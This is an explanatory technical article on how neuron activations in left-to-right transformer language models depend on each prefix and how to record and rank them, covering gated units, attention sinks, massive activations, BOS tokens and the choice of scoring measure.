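# Tracking neuron activations token by token in a left-to-right language model

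## What a unit computes at each prefix

A left-to-right language model is a neural network that processes a text from its beginning and, at every point, assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. It computes these probabilities using layers of small numerical parts called neurons or units. Each unit produces one number, its activation, at every step through the text. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, record these activations to find out which units are most active on which text, and how that list changes as a sentence grows word by word. The network's design determines which inputs an activation depends on, and therefore what researchers can conclude from it.

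The design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder that took in the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation piece by piece. The GPT, Llama and Qwen families use only the decoder (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

### From text to the residual stream

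A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Modern tokenizers mostly use methods such as byte-pair encoding. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes these methods as splitting text into strings of characters that occur often. A common word tends to be one token, while a rare word tends to be split into several.

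A prefix is the run of tokens from the start of the text up to and including a given position. If each word is one token, "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and computes one value per unit for each prefix. Prefixes end at token boundaries, so "I lo" is not a prefix of this sentence when "love" is a single token. A model given "I lo" would read a different token in place of "love".

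The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token. In the original transformer the list had 512 entries. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe everything after that as a series of additions to this vector. The running total at one position is the residual stream at that position. Every layer adds to it twice, once from attention and once from the feed-forward layer:

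m(t) = x(t) + attention(x(1), …, x(t))

x′(t) = m(t) + feedforward(m(t))

Here x(t) is the stream at position t when it enters a layer, m(t) is the stream halfway through the layer, and x′(t) is what the next layer receives.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head working at position t gives every permitted position a weight, multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at t. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately, using the same parameters at every position. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each of these two steps, again separately at each position.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at position t into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities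 for the token at position t + 1.

### Plain and gated units

A unit is one hidden dimension of a feed-forward layer. In the original design its activation is

a = g(m · w)

where m is the stream at the current position, w is the unit's own list of input weights, the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and g is a nonlinear function. Vaswani and colleagues used the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The unit then multiplies a second learned vector, its output vector, by the activation, and the layer adds up these products over all its units and puts the total into the stream. So the input weights fix when a unit is active, and the output vector fixes what it does then.

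The original transformer had 2,048 units in each layer. Current models have far more. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 units in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model from 2024. That is 14,336 per layer, or nearly 459,000 across the model's 32 layers. The model computes a new activation for each unit at every token.

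Most of these newer models use a gated unit, which has two lists of input weights, w and v:

a = Swish(m · w) × (m · v), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The first factor is the gate. When it is near zero, the unit passes on almost nothing, whatever the second factor is. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested this form, known as SwiGLU, and several related ones. A gated layer needs three weight matrices where a plain one needs two, so he cut the number of units by a third to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted missing text better than the rectifier did (log-perplexity 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better), and he offered no explanation. The PaLM, Llama and Qwen families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma uses a close relative with a different function in the gate. In code, the three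 matrices are usually called the gate, up and down projections (*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models*, 2024). A gated unit's activation is the product of the gate and up branches, which is the number that enters the down projection.

Gating changes what it means for a unit to be active. If m · w is 2, a plain unit with a rectifier has activation 2. A gated unit's gate is about 1.76, so its activation is about 5.3 if m · v is 3 and about −5.3 if m · v is −3. At −5.3, the unit adds its output vector to the stream just as strongly as at 5.3, but with the sign reversed. If m · w is −2, the plain unit's activation is exactly zero, while the gated unit's is small but nonzero, about −0.7 if m · v is 3.

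Exact zero activations are common in rectifier models and rare in gated ones. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, cite a finding that fewer than 5% of the units in OPT-175B, a 2022 rectifier model, are nonzero at any one token. They point out that gated functions have no interval of inputs that maps to zero. Nearly every unit in Llama, which is gated, is therefore nonzero at every prefix, so calling a unit "active" requires a threshold or a ranking.

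### Why later words leave earlier activations alone

The causal mask limits the sums in attention at position t to positions 1 to t. A head computes a score for every pair of positions, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights. Vaswani and colleagues set the score to minus infinity wherever the second position comes later than the first. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to the power of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get a weight of exactly zero. The mask is needed for training because the model is trained to predict the next token at all positions of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy the next token from the following position.

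Every unit's activation at position t is a function of the prefix that ends at t. This follows by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, the stream at position t depends only on token t and the position itself. Suppose that the stream entering some layer depends, at every position, only on the tokens up to that position. Attention at position t combines the streams at positions 1 to t, so its result depends only on tokens 1 to t. The feed-forward layer at position t takes only that result as input. The stream leaving the layer at position t therefore also depends only on tokens 1 to t, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

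| Position | Token just read | Text the activation depends on | Token the model is predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | I | the one after "I" |
| 2 | love | I love | the one after "I love" |
| 3 | dogs | I love dogs | the one after "I love dogs" |

One pass over "I love dogs" yields the activations for all three prefixes. Running the model separately on "I" and on "I love" would give the same numbers, apart from rounding. "I love dogs" and "I love cheese" have the same activations in every unit of every layer at the first two positions and can differ only at the third. Changing an early word, however, can change the activations at every later position. The activation at "dogs" depends on all of "I love dogs", so the same unit may have a quite different value at "dogs" in "She is afraid of dogs".

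None of this applies to BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a bidirectional model built from the encoder half of the transformer. BERT learns by filling in words hidden during training, and each position attends to the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues describe their smaller model as nearly identical in architecture to the first GPT apart from the attention mask. Because of that difference, adding "dogs" to "I love" changes the streams at "I" and "love" from the first attention step on, and the units above change with them. Recording BERT on the three prefixes takes three separate runs, which give three different sets of activations at "I". A single run on the full sentence gives values at "I" that already depend on "dogs", so they don't show what the network computes from "I" alone.

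### Persistence in recurrent networks

Researchers were tracking individual units through text before the transformer existed. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel source code, and coloured the text by the value of individual cells. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and fell with each character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if". The quotation cell tracked a stretch of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over at most 100.

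These were long short-term memory networks, in which a cell has a memory of its own:

c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × g

The cell's new value is its old value multiplied by f, the forget gate, plus a new contribution g multiplied by i, the input gate. The model recomputes f, i and g at each character. While f is 1 and i is 0, the cell's value doesn't change. To preserve a value over long distances, f must be very near 1. Even with f at 0.997, a cell that receives nothing new loses half its value over 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gate was above 0.9 almost all the time. When such a cell stays high through a quotation, it does so because the update carries its high value forward from one character to the next.

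A transformer unit has no term that carries its own previous activation forward. If a unit in layer 10 is highly active at "love", its output enters the residual stream there, and attention in layer 11 or later can carry it to "dogs". But the layer-10 unit at "dogs" gets its input from the layers below, which that output never reaches. Within a given text, no path leads from a unit's activation at one token to the same unit's activation at the next. (When a model generates text, there is an indirect path, because the activation can affect which token is produced, and that token becomes the next input.) If a unit stays at the top of the ranking for ten consecutive tokens, something has made its input favourable at each of them. That might be an earlier word that attention retrieves each time, a property the ten tokens share, or a component of the stream that is present on every text. The intuition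 from recurrent cells that a steady unit is "holding" something therefore needs separate evidence in a transformer.

### The word read and the word to come

At position 2 of "I love dogs", the model has just read "love" and outputs probabilities for the next word. The same residual stream carries information about the word just read and the prediction of the next one. A unit that reliably activates on "love" may therefore be responding to that word, or it may be raising the probability of words for things people are often said to love. Ranking text by the unit's activation gives the same result in either case.

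Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how information about the current and next tokens changes with depth. They trained transformers of the same size on the same news text and collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They then sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about a token. In the left-to-right model, information about the token just read fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In a model trained to fill gaps, as BERT is, information about the token at each position fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. They warn that such estimates are hard to make from finite samples, and they checked their results with other measures. The result concerns whole vectors in small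 models, so it only suggests that a single unit near the bottom is more likely to be reacting to the token just read, and one near the top to be helping to predict the next.

Work on a current-sized model fits those odds. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of units that matter together for a prediction. A group of nine that detects the plural ending *-s* lies in layers 0 to 6, and a group of eight that detects the adverb ending *-ly* lies in layers 0 and 1. A group of six that promotes "each" as the start of "each other" lies between layers 12 and 29. After "farmers often come together to help", the model gave "each" a probability of 0.81, and with those six units switched off its first choice became "their". An observer who noticed one of the six at this prefix could easily file it under "help", the word just read. (Shilov and colleagues picked units by their estimated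 influence on the prediction, so the six need not be the most active ones at that point.)

Some units do both jobs at once. Another of their groups has six units in layers 2 to 14, and 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed their tests end in the article "an". There, the six units promote words that begin with a vowel. The intact model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but with the group switched off it continued with "crucial". "Detects *an*" and "prepares a vowel" are both true of this group, but the first label leaves out why the detection is useful. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues for this kind of reason that a faithful description should cover both what activates a part of the model and what that part does to the output.

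Voita and colleagues describe another role, which is to preserve information in a token's vector that the model will need to build the vectors of later tokens. A unit in that role may have little effect on the prediction of the next word, and its effect may appear only several positions later, when attention retrieves the information the unit added.

The ambiguity affects the names researchers give to units. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) identifies a "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and tests the label by setting the neuron to values between −500 and 500 and measuring the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is". There, the name refers to a word the model has yet to produce, but elsewhere a "dog" unit is one that is active when "dog" has just appeared in the text. In "I love dogs", a unit that reacts to the animal's name would peak at the third position. A unit that helps predict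 the name would peak at the second, and its value there would be the same whatever came next.

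## Recording the activations without artefacts

Because one pass covers every prefix, the recording takes few steps:

1. Choose the model and the recording site. A plain unit offers two numbers: m · w, before the nonlinearity, and g(m · w), after it. A gated unit offers m · w, Swish(m · w), m · v and the product of the last two. The product is the unit's activation and the number to rank. It is worth storing m · w and m · v too, because the product follows from them but they can't be recovered from the product.
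2. Tokenize the whole text once and keep the list of token numbers. Prefix t is the first t entries of that list.
3. Run the model once on the full list and copy out the values at the chosen site in every layer.
4. Store one table per layer, with a row for each prefix and a column for each unit, and note the token and position beside each row. For Llama-3.1-8B the tables take up a little under a megabyte per token at 16 bits a value.
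5. Run two or three of the prefixes alone, from the same list, and compare the last row of each run with the matching row of the table.

The rows in step 5 will rarely match exactly. A computer rounds every intermediate sum, and it may add the same numbers in a different order for a short input than for a long one. With 16-bit numbers the results can differ at around the third digit, and with 32-bit numbers the difference nearly vanishes. If a clear difference remains at 32 bits, the two runs had different inputs. (The check can't catch a mistake that both runs share, such as the wrong recording site.)

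### Cuts, padding and pooled readings

The inputs most often differ because the prefixes were made by cutting the text instead of its token list. "The river b" ends in a token such as "b", which the full sentence doesn't contain. "The river " with a trailing space also causes a mismatch, since many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. In OPT, the 2022 Meta model family that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, "title" with a space before it and "title" without one are different tokens. Comparing token IDs reveals the mistake, because the prefix's IDs don't match the start of the full text's list.

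A word split into several tokens needs a rule for which token's activations represent it. If a tokenizer splits "riverbank" into "river" and "bank", the row at "river" is computed before the model has processed "bank". The usual choice is the last token, because that is the first point at which the model has processed the whole word, although the next token could still extend it, for example to "riverbanks". Keeping a row for every token and marking the word's last one leaves the choice open.

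Prefixes run as one batch must be padded to equal length, which can distort the recorded activations. Padding on the left moves the real tokens to later positions. This matters in GPT-2 and OPT, which add a learned vector for each absolute position and have some units that depend on it. Voita and colleagues found ten units in the second layer of OPT-125M that are active in fixed ranges of positions and together cover all positions. Unless the code corrects the position numbers, putting three padding tokens before an initial "The" gives it the position vector of a fourth token. Llama and Qwen use rotary embeddings, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens, so a shift alone does little, provided the attention mask hides the padding. Padding on the right keeps the real tokens in their original positions, but code that reads the last position of a shorter prefix then records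 a padding token's activations. A sign of this mistake is that short prefixes have suspiciously similar top units.

With long texts, some programs save memory by keeping only a sliding window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when the first few tokens dropped out of such a window, Xiao and colleagues saw perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rise by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens brought it back down. Other programs start a fresh run for each window, so each window has its own first token with the odd values that first tokens have, and the table shows spikes at regular intervals.

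Pooling activations over a prefix measures something different from reading the activation at its last token. Suppose a unit's activations at "The", "river" and "bank" are 0, 6 and 0. Reading the last token of each prefix gives 0, 6, 0. Taking the maximum over the prefix gives 0, 6, 6, and taking the average gives 0, 3, 2. The maximum can never fall as the text grows, so a study of which units stay among the most active would find persistence created by the pooling. Reading the last token is the right choice for tracking a sentence token by token, while the maximum suits a search for texts that contain something a unit responds to.

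### Why the first token is untypical

In most decoder-only models, many attention heads give a large share of their weight to the first token, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. A few entries of the residual stream also reach very large values at that token. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), counting an entry if it exceeded 100 and was at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B (2023), the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The name is slightly misleading here, because these are entries of the residual stream, not activations of units.

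The large values in the stream come from units, however. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced those in Llama-3-8B to the units of the second feed-forward layer, where they appear before they reach the stream. In Llama-2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, identify unit 7890 in the second layer (layer 1 in their count, which starts at zero). At the first token its gate opens and its other branch has a huge value, while at later tokens the unit is almost inactive. Its output vector is close to zero except in a few entries, including entry 2533, one of the two where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. So unit 7890 is likely to rank first in that layer at a one-word prefix, for almost any word.

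Almost any token can produce massive activations when it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested each token in the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. The same tokens rarely produced them at later positions.

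The causal mask explains why position matters more than the word. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas each later token receives a weighted average over several positions, which evens out differences. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by stopping a token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and that token became a new sink. Increasing its attention output's deviation from the average also made it a sink, but lengthening the whole output vector did not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues stress that the mask also reduces the first token's attention to multiplication by one fixed matrix, which pushes nearly every first token towards the direction that the early feed-forward layer amplifies. The two accounts differ on what that layer picks up, but both start from the fact that the first token attends only to itself.

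GPT-2's attention sink forms differently. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) erased the first token's embedding in the smallest GPT-2 but kept its position vector, and the sink kept 99.7% of its strength. When they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, it fell to 3%.

The effect on later layers matters most for a ranking. When a few entries of the stream are thousands of times larger than the rest, the rescaling before each later step shrinks everything else to almost nothing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared quite different inputs to Qwen3-4B and found that, once the large values had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for all of them. At the first position, the units in the middle layers therefore get almost the same input whatever the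 first word is. (Layers near the end cancel the large entries again.) The top-k set for the prefix "The" mostly describes the first position, and its small overlap with the set for "The river" has little to do with the word "river". Running five or six unrelated words as one-word prefixes shows how strong this effect is in a given model. The more their top-k sets agree, the less each row describes its word.

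Llama-2-7B relies on its massive activations, so they are not measurement error. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values instead changed almost nothing. They behave like constants, so they are of little use for telling prefixes apart.

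Massive activations can also occur after the first token. Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, but Llama-2-7B also has them at the first full stop or newline, and Mistral-7B at some words like "and" and "of". Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, showed that the first attention layer of Llama 2 can't distinguish a long run of one word from a first token, so the run activates the same units. Filling the space before a test word with "the the the" is therefore a poor way to vary its position. Recording the length of the residual stream vector beside each row and flagging the outliers is safer than relying on a list of suspect tokens.

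Some newer designs may not need flags. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that one extra rescaling at the end of each block cut the largest entry from 3,818 to 520 but left the sinks about as common. Attention with a gate that depends on the current input removed nearly all of the very large entries and the sinks.

### Adding a begin-of-sequence token

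Llama and Mistral use a special begin-of-sequence token, or BOS, at the start of every text. Qwen and Pythia do not (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Position Zero Special?*). With a BOS, "The" moves to the second position and has an earlier token to attend to. Most of the unusual activations then appear in the BOS row, which the researcher can drop while keeping the row for "The".

The effect of leaving out the BOS token varies by model. Peng and colleagues counted how often a head gives the first position more than 0.3 of its attention weight. In Llama-3.1-8B this was 93.7% with a BOS and 89.4% without, and the two figures were practically equal from the third layer on. In Mistral-7B it fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. They attribute the drop to Mistral's sliding-window attention, under which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one. Mistral still has massive activations without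 a BOS, however. Oh and colleagues found that they occur at the first full stop, or at the BOS when there is one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) concludes that a model always trained with a BOS in front loses its attention sink when the BOS is missing, which fits Mistral but not Llama. The sensible default is to follow the format used in training.

For models without a BOS, an end-of-text token can take its place. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) put one in front of every text they ran through OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024. They note that TransformerLens, a widely used recording library, does this by default and that Hugging Face's library does not, so the same sentence can give different activations in each. The tokenizer and the recording code can also each add a BOS, leaving two at the start of the text. Peng and colleagues found that a second BOS raised Llama-3.1-8B's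 loss only from 2.66 to 2.68, while eight raised it to 2.93. A double BOS is therefore easy to miss in the model's output, but it is visible in a printed list of tokens.

The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token also distorts averages. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis excluded it when they looked for units that respond to particular tokens, because it accounted for most of the activations of many units. Suppose a unit's activation is 500 at the BOS token and 0.1 at the other 999 tokens of a text. Its average is about 0.6, six times its value at every other token. A baseline should therefore exclude the first position.

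### Four sign cases in gated units

In a gated unit, m · w (the gate) and m · v (the input) can each be positive or negative. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so a negative gate lets only a small part of the input through.

| Gate | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small |
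| negative | negative | positive, usually small |

The activation alone doesn't show whether the gate and input were both positive or both negative, although the unit may be responding to quite different text in each case. Gerstner and Schütze show this with unit 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output vector promotes the word "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its input negative, and the strongest examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". When both were positive, they found no pattern. When both were negative, which happened 17% of the time, the strongest examples were places where "again" was the next word or a plausible one, such as after "once". Those activations never rose above 1.58, whereas the unit's extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its largest activations would have missed the one case that was easy to interpret.

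The sign of a gated activation also has no fixed meaning. Flipping the signs of both v and the output vector flips the sign of every activation of that unit but leaves the layer's output unchanged. A ranking that keeps only positive values therefore drops units because of an arbitrary choice of sign that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Tools

To build a table of prefixes, you need the raw values for your own text. TransformerLens provides them as "hook_pre" (the gate before Swish), "hook_pre_linear" (the input branch) and "hook_post" (the final activation). If you load the model through Hugging Face's library, a few lines of code attached to the down projection can capture its input, which is the final activation. Most of the other tools that Gerstner and Schütze survey show precomputed results or serve a narrower purpose.

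| Tool | What it exposes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | internal values during a run on any text | the model needs support; OLMo required a modified copy |
| CircuitsVis | text coloured by activation | displays values, doesn't record them |
| GLUScope | frequency of each sign case and the 16 strongest examples in each | OLMo-7B; web pages for a few units, data for all |
| Neuroscope | texts with the highest activations for each unit | no sign cases; lacks newer models |
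| Transformer Debugger | examples from several ranges of activation, with explanations by GPT-4 | small models, mainly GPT-2 small |
| LM-Debugger | most active units behind one prediction, which the user can adjust | starts from a prediction |
| NeuroX | code to run a model on a dataset and display its units | small models and datasets |
| Neuronpedia | mainly learned features, which combine many units | not built for single units |

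Ecco, a visualization library from 2021, can also group units that are active together. GLUScope's data come from a run over about 20 million tokens, which took five days on a single GPU, so checking whether someone has already published such a run for the model being studied could save time.

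## Choosing what "most active" means

To rank units by how active they are, a researcher has to choose a measure to sort by. At least six measures are in use, and they can rank different units first at the same prefix. In the formulas below, a is a unit's activation at the prefix, μ is its baseline (its average activation over a large, varied body of text), σ is the standard deviation of its activation over that text, and L is the length of its output vector.

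| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Raw activation | a |
| Absolute value | abs(a) |
| Share of the layer | abs(a) / (sum of abs(a) over all units in the layer) |
| Distance from baseline | (a − μ) / σ |
| Activation times output length | abs(a) × L |
| Estimated effect | a × (rate at which the prediction changes with a) |

Take three invented units in one layer at the prefix "The river bank":

| | A | B | C |
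|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Baseline | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Output length | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Distance from baseline | 0.4 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Activation times output length | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Neuron A ranks first by raw activation, B by activation times the length of its output weight vector, and C by distance from its baseline. A is near 6 on almost any text, so its high rank has little to do with rivers or banks. C is normally close to zero and has risen far above its usual range, but it adds only a short vector to the residual stream. B adds the longest vector of the three.

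### What each score measures

Raw activation is enough for plain units with a rectifier. Gated units can have large negative activations, so the absolute value is safer for them. *SelectInfer* (2026), a method for running models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on small devices, sums the absolute activation of each unit over many tokens to decide which units to load. A unit like A should rank high for this purpose, because the model uses it all the time.

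Within a layer, the share ranks units in the same order as the absolute value. The share is useful for comparing prefixes or layers, because it shows whether a few units account for most of the activity. If A, B and C were the whole layer, A's share would be 55%. The units that produce massive activations are much more extreme cases. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B in which the output vector of a single unit, 1417, largely determines the layer's output whenever one entry of the incoming stream is large enough. Both branches of the unit grow in proportion to that entry, so the unit's activation grows with the square of the entry.

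Distance from baseline removes units like A from the top of the list. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) standardizes units this way to make their magnitudes comparable. But the score strongly favours rarely active units. If a unit is at zero except on a fraction p of tokens, where it always has the same positive value, its distance from baseline on those tokens is √((1 − p)/p), whatever that value is. A unit active on one token in ten scores 3, while one active on one token in a thousand scores about 32. A token detector for an uncommon word will therefore usually rank above a context unit that is active throughout a tenth of all texts. Estimating σ reliably for rarely active units also takes a lot of text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) computes each unit's average and standard deviation over 100 million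 tokens. With a much smaller sample, some units will have a σ of almost zero and an extremely high score the first time they become active.

Multiplying a unit's activation by the length of its output vector gives the length of the vector it adds to the stream. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) argues for this measure on the grounds that activation alone measures only how strongly a unit responds, and output length alone measures only its potential influence. The product ignores direction, so two units can both score high even if the vectors they add cancel out. "Entropy neurons" also have long output vectors that barely affect which tokens rank highest.

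In one small test, the product was worse than activation alone at finding units whose removal disrupts the model's prediction. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, switched off the top ten units under several scores in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, and measured the probability the model still gave to the true last token of ten hateful sentences. The average was 0.987 when they chose units by output length, 0.396 by the product, and 0.007 by absolute activation. But the units with the largest activations were probably ones the model needs everywhere, because switching off the top ten for one sentence left the last token of another with a probability of only 0.005.

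### Estimating the effect on the prediction

The most direct score is the change in the prediction when a unit's activation becomes zero. Measuring it exactly takes one extra run per unit, which means 36,864 runs for each prefix in the smallest GPT-2. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a first-order approximation instead:

P(y | a) − P(y | 0) ≈ a × ∂P/∂a

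Here y is the output of interest and P is its probability. A single backward pass through the model gives the slope ∂P/∂a for every unit.

The approximation treats a curve as a straight line, and it can be badly wrong when the model is confident. Suppose the probability of a word is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the unit's activation, and a is 6. The probability is 0.998, and setting the unit to zero would lower it to 0.5, so the true effect is about 0.50. The slope at a = 6 is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of 0.015. Integrated gradients, which *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied to single units, avoids this by raising the activation in steps from zero to its actual value and averaging the slopes.

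*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with a newer method, RelP, on Llama 3.1 8B. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, for example by holding the attention weights fixed, and then multiplies activation by slope. It needed one backward pass, compared with ten for the paper's version of integrated gradients, and found smaller sets of units that accounted for the model's behaviour.

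Ranking units by their effect on a prediction requires choosing a target, and the ranking depends on that choice. After "The river bank", the units that raise the score of "was" may not be the ones that raise the score of "of". Arora and colleagues used as their target the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". For questions about state capitals, they used the sum of the scores of the five most likely tokens. They also counted the same unit at two positions as two separate items. This way, a ranking by effect on the prediction after "bank" can include a unit's activation at "river", which a ranking of only the activations at "bank" would leave out.

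Even the choice between probability and its logarithm changes which units rank highest. In Llama-7B (2023), *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found that ranking by the increase in probability favours the deepest layers, while ranking by the increase in log-probability also picks out units in moderately deep ones. As a prediction builds up, the log-probability rises steadily through the earlier part, whereas most of the rise in probability comes near the end.

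### Comparing units in different layers

Raw activations from different layers shouldn't be ranked together. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) measured the average absolute activation in each feed-forward layer and found that it was low in the shallow layers and rose with depth. The pattern was similar for texts on different subjects. A single ranking over such a model will contain mostly units from deep layers, both after the first token of "The river bank" and after the whole phrase.

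The scale of a gated activation, like its sign, is partly arbitrary. Doubling the input weights v and halving the output vector doubles every activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two units with the same effect on the layer's output could therefore have activations of 2 and 20. This rescaling changes raw activation, absolute value and share, but not distance from baseline, activation times output length or estimated effect.

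Activation times output length is not directly comparable across layers. The stream is rescaled before each later step, so a vector of length 6 has more influence when the stream has length 20 than when it has length 200. Dividing by the stream's length roughly corrects for this, but ranking each layer separately is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues report a unit's properties as percentiles among the units of its own layer, which allows comparison between layers and between models. However, percentiles hide differences in scale, since every layer has a top 1% even if none of its units matter at that prefix.

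### How many units to keep

The choice of k affects how much the top-k results depend on near-ties. If the scores of GPT-2 small's units were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the tenth highest would be about 3.5, and the gap between it and the eleventh would be about 0.03. The hundredth would be about 2.8, with a gap of less than 0.004 to the next. Tiny changes in the input can therefore change which units are in the set. Repeating the analysis with k at 10, 30 and 100 shows whether a finding depends on the choice of k.

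Ten units are also few compared with the number that take part in even a simple prediction. To test sets of different sizes, Arora and colleagues kept the k units with the highest estimated effects, set the others to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. They needed about 200 units to preserve nearly all of it. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used a threshold instead and kept every unit whose estimated effect was at least 0.5% of the total score. That left 257 units, from which they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Unlike a fixed k, a threshold lets the number of units vary with the input.

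### Why there is always a winner

Some unit always ranks first, even when the input is a random string of tokens or the network is untrained. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward units (12 layers of 3,072). Among that many independent standard normal values, the largest is typically about 4, and it lies between 3.7 and 4.8 in 95% of samples. For the nearly 459,000 units of Llama-3.1-8B, it is typically about 4.7. A single normal value exceeds 4 only about 3 times in 100,000, so a value of 4 would be remarkable in a unit chosen beforehand, but chance alone would typically produce one that large in the top-ranked unit.

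Real activations are neither normal nor independent. Gurnee and colleagues found that most units in GPT-2 and the similar Pythia models have a roughly normal distribution before the nonlinearity. The exceptions are the 1–5% of units they call universal, meaning that each separately trained copy of the model has a unit that is active on the same inputs. These units are usually negative and occasionally very high. They can score far above 4, so the normal calculation understates the highest score. Gurnee and colleagues also found many near-duplicates among the universal units, so several units in a top-k set can represent practically the same response. Duplication lowers the effective number of draws, but this barely reduces the highest score, since the largest of only 10,000 normal values is still about 3.8.

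A high rank in one sentence is therefore weak evidence that a unit is related to that sentence. Running the same sentence again doesn't help, because the same unit will rank first. Choosing the unit on one text and scoring it on others solves this problem. If a unit reached 4 at "The river bank" by coincidence, its average distance from baseline in new sentences about river banks should be near 0.

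### Reading topics off the top-ranked dimensions

*Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023) tests whether a ranking can reveal what a collection of texts is about. Lim and Lauw ran four sizes of GPT-2 over several collections and gave each token ten votes in every layer for the most highly activated dimensions. They kept the dimensions with enough votes for the next step. The dimensions in this experiment were entries of the residual stream, although Lim and Lauw also studied feed-forward units.

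Lim and Lauw used the votes only to choose the dimensions, and took the words from the model's weights. For each chosen dimension, they took the 900 tokens it promotes most and the 900 it suppresses most, and searched them for groups of ten words that tend to occur together. They scored each group by coherence, which is higher when its words appear together more often than chance would predict. On a collection of 16,309 newsgroup posts, sets of 20 topics from GPT-2 had a coherence between 0.164 and 0.197, while the best conventional topic model reached 0.085. GPT-2 also scored highest on the three other collections.

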